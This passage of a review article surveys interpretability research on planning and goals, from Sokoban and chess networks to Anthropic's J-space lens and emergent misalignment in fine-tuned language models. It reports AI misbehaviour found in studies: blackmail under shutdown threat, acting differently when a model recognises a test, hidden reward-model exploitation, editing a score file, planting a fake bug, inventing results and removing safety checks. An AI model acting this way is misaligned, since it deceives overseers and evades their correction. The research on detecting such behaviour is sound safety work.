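It's also debatable whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that it doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, partly because they had failed to find such values with a probe. In 2025, after discovering the competition between channels, they argued that activations in the path channels partly act as values. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. The disagreement is partly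 about what counts as search, since the network builds alternatives and discards some of them, but compares them square by square instead of scoring each complete plan.

To retarget a search, as Wentworth proposes, an experimenter would need a place to write in a new destination. In this network, the kernels that start paths at targets seem to largely determine the destination. Editing them might send boxes to a new kind of destination, but these experiments changed only the agent's routes and next moves.

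### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network that suggests promising moves, called the policy network, with a separate search program that explores where they lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search program. This network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, and it plays well enough to reach a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

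A network could play well by recognising patterns in the current position, without considering any future moves. To find positions where that would be difficult, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, which makes sense only because White's rook can give checkmate on h4 after a pawn captures the knight.

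The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch them one square at a time. For every puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original and measured the damage in log odds,

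$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct first move.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The network therefore depends heavily on information stored at a square that matters only later in the game.

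Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each combination of sending and receiving square. Setting the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

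These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. The selected puzzles also contained many sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the 2024 analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. A probe could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. The attention head that stood out in the 2024 analysis mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, so "look-ahead" may cover several related mechanisms.

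Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line, and reports that disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one possible future.

### Correct moves that the network rejects

A network won't necessarily follow a plan found inside it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its computation stopped at any given layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the correct move, but the final output was a different move.

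The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and, as before, cutting the same attention connection made the correct first move less likely. But 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the network's late layers favour safe play.

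To test this, they steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles that it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the failures, although the researchers haven't worked out how the late layers implement it.

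The training objective doesn't seem to cause these failures. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the search program's results, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the failed puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average. Safe play probably works well in most training games, and the network also plays safe in positions where doing so fails.

An investigator who read the plan and assumed the network would follow it would have predicted the wrong move in every one of these puzzles. The steering experiment also doesn't settle whether the preference for safety is a second aim alongside winning, much as the maze network tended to move toward both cheese and a corner, or a rule of thumb about how to win. The rule of thumb seems the more natural description because safe play usually does help.

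### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can describe Leela's future moves easily because people have names for the pieces and squares. But a system that plays better than any human may rely on concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn some of these concepts from AlphaZero, which mastered chess only by playing against itself.

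Schut and colleagues developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and found positions that illustrated each one. In a study, four of the world's top grandmasters all became better at solving these positions after working with them. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that goes beyond what humans already know, but that people can still learn it.

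This is encouraging evidence that superhuman concepts need not be incomprehensible, since it shows that some experts can learn some of them. But the study included only four people, all top grandmasters and so unusually well prepared, which is too few to show how hard such concepts are to learn in general. It could also test only the concepts its method could extract, so it may have missed the hardest ones.

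A player who learns to solve the positions better may still be unable to say what the concept is, just as someone can learn to recognise a regional accent from examples without being able to list the sounds that distinguish it. If such a concept were part of a system's goal, an overseer would also need to know what it implies in situations unlike the examples. In chess, a strong engine can be used to check whether a move is good, but there may be no similar way to check whether someone has understood an unfamiliar goal.

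### Plans for a goal that was already known

The rules of both games fix the goal, so the researchers knew before they began that solving a Sokoban level means putting boxes on targets and that winning at chess means checkmating the opponent. They used this knowledge to decide what to look for. Bush and colleagues probed for the directions of future pushes because any plan for solving Sokoban has to include them. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela failed because they would have struggled to show that the network was looking ahead along some other line without knowing which one.

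The Sokoban researchers had hoped to learn about goals as well as plans. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about the early stages of the project, Garriga-Alonso (2023) said he expected to find candidate plans inside the network, along with evaluations of how well each one served the network's objective. He had avoided language models because their goals seemed hard to probe for. Later slides by Taufeeque and colleagues still list identifying a network's true goal as an aim. The project has explained in detail how one network makes plans, but it hasn't tested whether investigators could discover a goal they didn't already know.

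A readable plan could still provide a clue to the network's goal. Someone who had never heard of Sokoban might notice that the paths in the network's channels end on targets. But every training level had four boxes and four targets, so these paths fit both "find a target for every box" and "find a box for every target". To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to try levels with unequal numbers of boxes and targets, or find an edit to the network that changes one aim but not the other.

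## Unspoken concepts in Claude

A language model has no rules that fix its goal, as a game-playing system does, but researchers can still look for plans inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They built an approximate copy of the network from components that are easier to label, then traced which components influenced which others on a given prompt. After a first line ending in "grab it", components for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" components, the second line ended in "habit" instead. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

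The Jacobian lens, a newer method that is easier to apply, turns the activations at any point in a network into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used it to repeat the rhyming experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended with "morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been fitting earlier words to an ending it hadn't yet written.

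### How the lens turns activations into words

A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how much each output of a function changes when someone slightly changes each input. Here the input is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, written $h_{\ell,t}$. The output is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

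$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the network's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm rescales the numbers, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

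Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and later layers on average swap them, so $J_\ell h = (1, 3)$. Suppose also that the vocabulary has only two words, "ant", scored by the first number, and "spider", scored by the second. If we leave out the rescaling, the scores are 1 and 3, and softmax gives "spider" 88% and "ant" 12%. The logit lens, an older method, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$, so it would be applied to the original $(3, 1)$ and would rank "ant" first.

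The averaging separates a concept's usual effect on the model's output from its effect in the current text. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a representation of "spider" pushes it towards "8". Across many unrelated texts, the same representation mostly makes the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later. The average keeps this common effect, so the lens shows "spider" even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

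Outsiders can try this on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a readout from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs, ending in "has". "Spiders" appeared in the readout at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, the readout shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

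### Changing an unspoken step

To test whether Claude uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation pointed in the directions for two words, then swapped the two values and left the rest unchanged. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, random swaps within the same category produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

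Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that later layers computed the answer from the concept. This is evidence against the swap only inserting the answer, which could happen if the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6".

The method also showed how a model made a choice. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a record of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They then told it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the lens after "happy", and words such as "switch" appeared after "sad". Swapping the two sets of words reversed the model's choice in both cases. The prompt supplied the goal in this experiment, and the lens showed the strategy the model chose to meet it.

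Swaps are less reliable when one concept has to serve many purposes. The researchers tested 16 kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital or its language, and the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised the number to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap.

### A small set that carries reasoning

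Usually about 25 of the lens's word directions are clearly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but they argue that it carries most of the model's deliberate reasoning. They compare it to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which proposes that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared store that all of them can read.

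In one test of the claim, the researchers represented the hidden concept in each of 90 questions by averaging activations from related prompts, without using the lens. They then split each representation into the part inside the J-space, typically 10% to 15% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the rest worked in 6% of trials.

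A swap can also affect some uses of a fact but not others. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

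In the broadest experiments, the researchers suppressed the whole J-space by removing the ten most active word directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model coped much better with maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

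Any kind of damage might impair performance more on harder tasks, so the suppression results alone don't show that the J-space is specialised for reasoning. The Spanish experiment is better evidence because every task depended on the same fact. But the researchers can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that one could define "automatic" tasks as those that don't. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

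The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, assess the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They distinguish two functions of conscious processing, making information available for flexible use and monitoring the system's own states. They conclude that the J-space performs the first and shows preliminary signs of the second. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache also think that 25 active words overstates the capacity, since many are aspects of the same idea. When the words in a list were unrelated, only one or two were present at a single layer.

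### Replications on open models

The commentary includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and computed the average from only 25 short prompts. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the experiments on several languages worked. But for questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden concept, so the replication didn't rule out the worry about planted answers. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy.

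The rhyming and arithmetic experiments failed on Qwen. Nanda thinks this could plausibly be due to experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a workspace, so these failures are only weak evidence against the results on Claude, but they are a reason not to assume that every language model works this way. Further tests should be easier now that Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, have made the lens available for 12 open models.

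### Active concepts and actual aims

A concept can be active in a model because the model has to avoid saying it. In a test inspired by Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. In one task Claude had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the first task. In the second, it made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, so the model apparently needed the concept to avoid giving that answer.

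The same problem arises when the concept is a harmful act. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another, so "blackmail" could belong to a plan, a temptation, or the suspicion that someone is testing for blackmail.

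An experiment on preferences comes closer to showing what the model favours. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became much more prominent in the lens than when they made it pick the option it preferred. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had rejected. The lens therefore showed a conflict that was missing from the text, although the researchers had first learned the preference from the model's choices.

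Training can also add concepts that change what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They later tested it without asking for reflection. In 27 transcripts where an agent had planted a fake software bug and claimed to have found it, the trained model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before training. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model's. This is good evidence that the added concepts made the reports more honest, although it doesn't show that honesty had become a goal the model would pursue by new means.

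### Recognising a test

In the blackmail test, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early, and the model often wrote that the situation was clearly a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on knowing that it was being tested. To find out, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", from the J-space.

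| | Unedited model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says the situation is a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Nanda raises a less interesting explanation. The edit may only stop the model from writing words like "test", and not having written them may change how it reasons afterward. He still expects a real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the edited model's rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts in that many runs. So not mentioning a test probably doesn't explain the change by itself, though the numbers are small.

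In most of the edited runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The 13 attempts show that Sonnet 4.5 will sometimes resort to blackmail when it takes the threat of shutdown seriously, but establishing that it has a standing goal of staying in operation would require evidence from situations where it could protect itself in other ways.

### Traces of planted aims

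Two further experiments used models with planted aims, which researchers can also use to score and compare methods. Marks and colleagues had trained one to please flawed reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned, for example, that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and that it should hide its efforts to exploit such biases. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of the model's answers to three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests where a bias applied, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words for all three kinds, but neither appeared in a comparison model without the planted aim.

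Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens doesn't depend on differences between inputs, so it can still show a concept that is always active. Nanda is impressed by this result but warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time. The two words might reflect this effect rather than a goal. This experiment only read the concepts, so it doesn't show that they cause the model to add chocolate to recipes.

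MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the other model on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks and then on tasks where it learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers describe it as disposed to write malicious code. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made its answer begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", whereas in a normal model it showed words such as "code" and "request".

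These words were already present after the model had read the documents but before it had received any reward for cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read about. Later training on coding tasks strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, as one would expect if the words also tracked the model's disposition to cheat.

### Internal readings in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, reporting its abilities and safety test results. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an episode that shows how reading a model's internal workings can change the interpretation of its behaviour. An AI auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, and it chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned false results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 didn't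 mention these results and instead described made-up research progress.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the false results, the top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides manipulative text in material the model reads. It seems to have ignored them for that reason, not to cover for the company that built it. The mistake doesn't explain why it invented other results.

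Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes episodes from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. The paper reports that "manipulation" was active as the model typed the false figures, and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. In another, the model failed to find a bug in some code and planted one. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception.

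In both cases, the readings make it less likely that the model made an innocent mistake, but they don't show why it cheated. It may have been trying to get a high score, please the user, or just finish the task, and these aims would lead to different behaviour in other situations. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that auditors then check in other ways. He also expects it to produce many false positives, and looks forward to seeing its results in future system cards.

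### What the lens can miss

The lens has a direction only for concepts that fit in a single token. It shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, which a reader has to combine, and an aim without a short name might not appear in any recognisable form. Some lists make no sense even to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, either because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read what they hold.

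More than 90% of the variation in activations also lies outside the J-space. Much of it seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could end up there if training reinforced it until it became automatic. The Spanish passage shows how this could mislead an investigator. "Spanish" was active while the model continued the passage, but replacing it with "French" did not change the language the model wrote in.

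## Harmful dispositions nobody set out to train

Training sometimes gives a language model harmful tendencies that its developers never intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

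Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against human values or its developers' intentions. In this case, the misalignment spread far beyond the task in the training examples.

### The rates and the classroom control

A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence, so that gibberish wouldn't count as harmful. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

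In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests to say it was for a security class. A model trained on these examples showed little of the broad effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code didn't produce it either. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change. One explanation is that training also teaches the model what kind of author would write such an answer. Someone who gives insecure code to a student who asked for it is being helpful, but someone who gives it to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious.

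Later results make the control seem less convincing. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the classroom versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf also reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly at the largest sizes. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the questions.

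### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated what changes inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, had a similar effect to training on insecure code. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ten quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

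They then used a sparse autoencoder to split activations from the middle of the network into 2.1 million components. They compared each component's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

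The strongest component responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially ones that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

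The component's activity also increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one in their comparison. They had picked the component partly because its activity rose in several of these models, so new models would provide a stricter test. In another experiment, they mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data. The component became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. Developers could therefore use the component to detect a problem before the behaviour appears, at least when they already know which component to watch.

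Several of the other nine components respond to sarcasm or satire. Turning up the toxic persona component produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas turning up one of the sarcasm components did produce errors. No single component matched the full pattern of behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

### How quickly further training reverses it

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the change with very little training. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But after further training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training in an unrelated field may therefore suppress the broad tendency without undoing what the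 model learned.

In the experiments reported in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the misaligned model also recovered almost immediately, but largely because the aligned training answers differed in length from the misaligned ones. Once the experimenters corrected for this, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Nadaf points out that the paper gives no percentages. The experiments also used different data from OpenAI's, so they don't show that answer length explains the OpenAI result, but they are a reason to check for such effects before calling a repair permanent.

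### One direction across differently trained models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a single direction could control much of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B. They computed a steering vector from a misaligned model's harmful and harmless answers, then made the original model misaligned by adding that vector to it. According to Nadaf, removing this direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

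Removing one direction made harmful answers rare across many subjects, so these answers probably depend on a shared step. If the model had learned a separate bad habit for each subject, the removal should have fixed only some of them. The results from the other models suggest that different training data can affect the same step.

Finding a way to control a behaviour may not explain how the behaviour works. Soligo and colleagues caution that the underlying representation may have more dimensions than the one they found.

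Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced part of the effect to particular attention heads in a smaller Qwen model. They fine-tuned three copies, one each on bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model.

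| Training data | Misaligned answers, unedited | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the top heads made a much larger difference than random ones in two of the three models. The heads don't account for all the misalignment, since 11% to 23% of the answers remained misaligned.

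### Whether the model takes on a character

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a bad one because such a character would give the answers in the fine-tuning examples. The character then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open models. Steering a single component produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these components, they found many stories about villains and domination.

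Nadaf looked for the character in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious, so the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences and removed them throughout a later harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

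This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used structure already present in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions are responsible only for the spread to other subjects. All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to act evil, distance had no consistent relationship with harmfulness. In *What Shapes Emergent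 Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

They also found that the direction is not always shared. In one open model, the directions from medical and financial training were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. An overseer who assumed that removing one direction would fix every misaligned model could therefore make the problem worse.

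These results count against a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but they are compatible with a character that becomes active mainly in situations resembling its training, or with several characters. Haseeb and Tahir's shared heads don't settle whether there is one character or several, because all three of their models learned from bad advice in a similar format. Domingues and colleagues add behavioural evidence for variety. Across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they showed, such as deception, discrimination or flattery.

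### Why a harmful character is not yet a goal

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, and a character is a set of dispositions that tend to go together. A model can have either without working toward any outcome. A bad-tempered clerk may be rude to every customer without trying to achieve anything. If a customer didn't notice an insult, the clerk wouldn't need to find another way to deliver it.

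Most of these experiments grade single answers to single questions, so the model never encounters an obstacle or has a chance to try other means. A model that praises violence in conversation might not pursue it if given tools and several days to work. Testing for a goal requires more than grading single answers. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) looks for an internal state that forms before the action, can be carried out in different ways and lasts until the action is complete. It reports that reading this state also gives information about a misaligned model's intentions. Turning up the toxic persona changes the style and content of answers, but doesn't show that the component meets these conditions.

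In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tests, such as altering a test so that faulty code would pass. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic persona was more active in it than in a model trained without cheating. The model trained on cheating was also more likely to remove safety checks in scenarios where they stood in the way of an objective such as efficiency. Removing the checks looks like a sub-goal because it serves that objective. But the scenario supplied the objective, so the result doesn't establish a standing goal of escaping oversight.

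The character a model plays may still affect which goals it adopts. If a model plays a villain while it has access to someone's email, it might choose the tasks a villain would choose. Identifying the character could then help an investigator predict the model's goals without finding any of them directly.

### Utility functions fitted to choices

An agent with a goal prefers some states of the world to others, so researchers have also studied the stated preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included a fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

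They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because a model's choices vary, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability $p$ that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution.

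Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 69% of the time, and the kayak over $10 in cash 84% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every variance be 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The horse's utility must then be 0.5 higher than the kayak's, and the kayak's must be 1 higher than the cash's. Utilities of 1.5 for the horse, 1 for the kayak and 0 for the cash fit both results, and they predict that the model will choose the horse over the cash 93% of the time. If it usually chooses the cash instead, its preferences are circular, and no utility function describes them well.

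Such circular preferences became rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They also tended to value intermediate states according to their likely outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The utilities therefore seem to reflect some understanding of means and ends.

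Mazeika and colleagues next trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations it produced. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. This resembles the finding that some neurons in monkeys track the value of juices, but the evidence is weaker. Experimenters have shown that the monkeys' choices depend on those neurons, whereas Mazeika and colleagues left the equivalent test, editing the models' internal representations, to future work. They did change one model's preferences by retraining it, but that doesn't show that the model uses the information the probes found.

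### Whether the preferences depend on the question

A common objection to fitted utilities is that a language model's answers can shift with the wording of a question. Sclar and colleagues documented in 2023 how sensitive language models are to superficial features of a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated their survey on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, using seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and different labels for the options. They also placed the questions after long passages of programming work. The utilities from the different versions of the survey were highly correlated.

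These checks answer the objection for the overall ranking, but less so for particular comparisons. A model could consistently rank curing a disease above receiving a kayak while giving inconsistent answers about two outcomes it values almost equally. All the variations also forced a choice between two options, so they don't show how the models would respond if they could decline to choose.

The order of the options also mattered. When they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues reply that always choosing the same letter is how a model expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices much better. That improvement is a reasonable defence of averaging, but it doesn't prove that the models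 were indifferent, because averaging would also help if a bias towards one letter concealed weak preferences.

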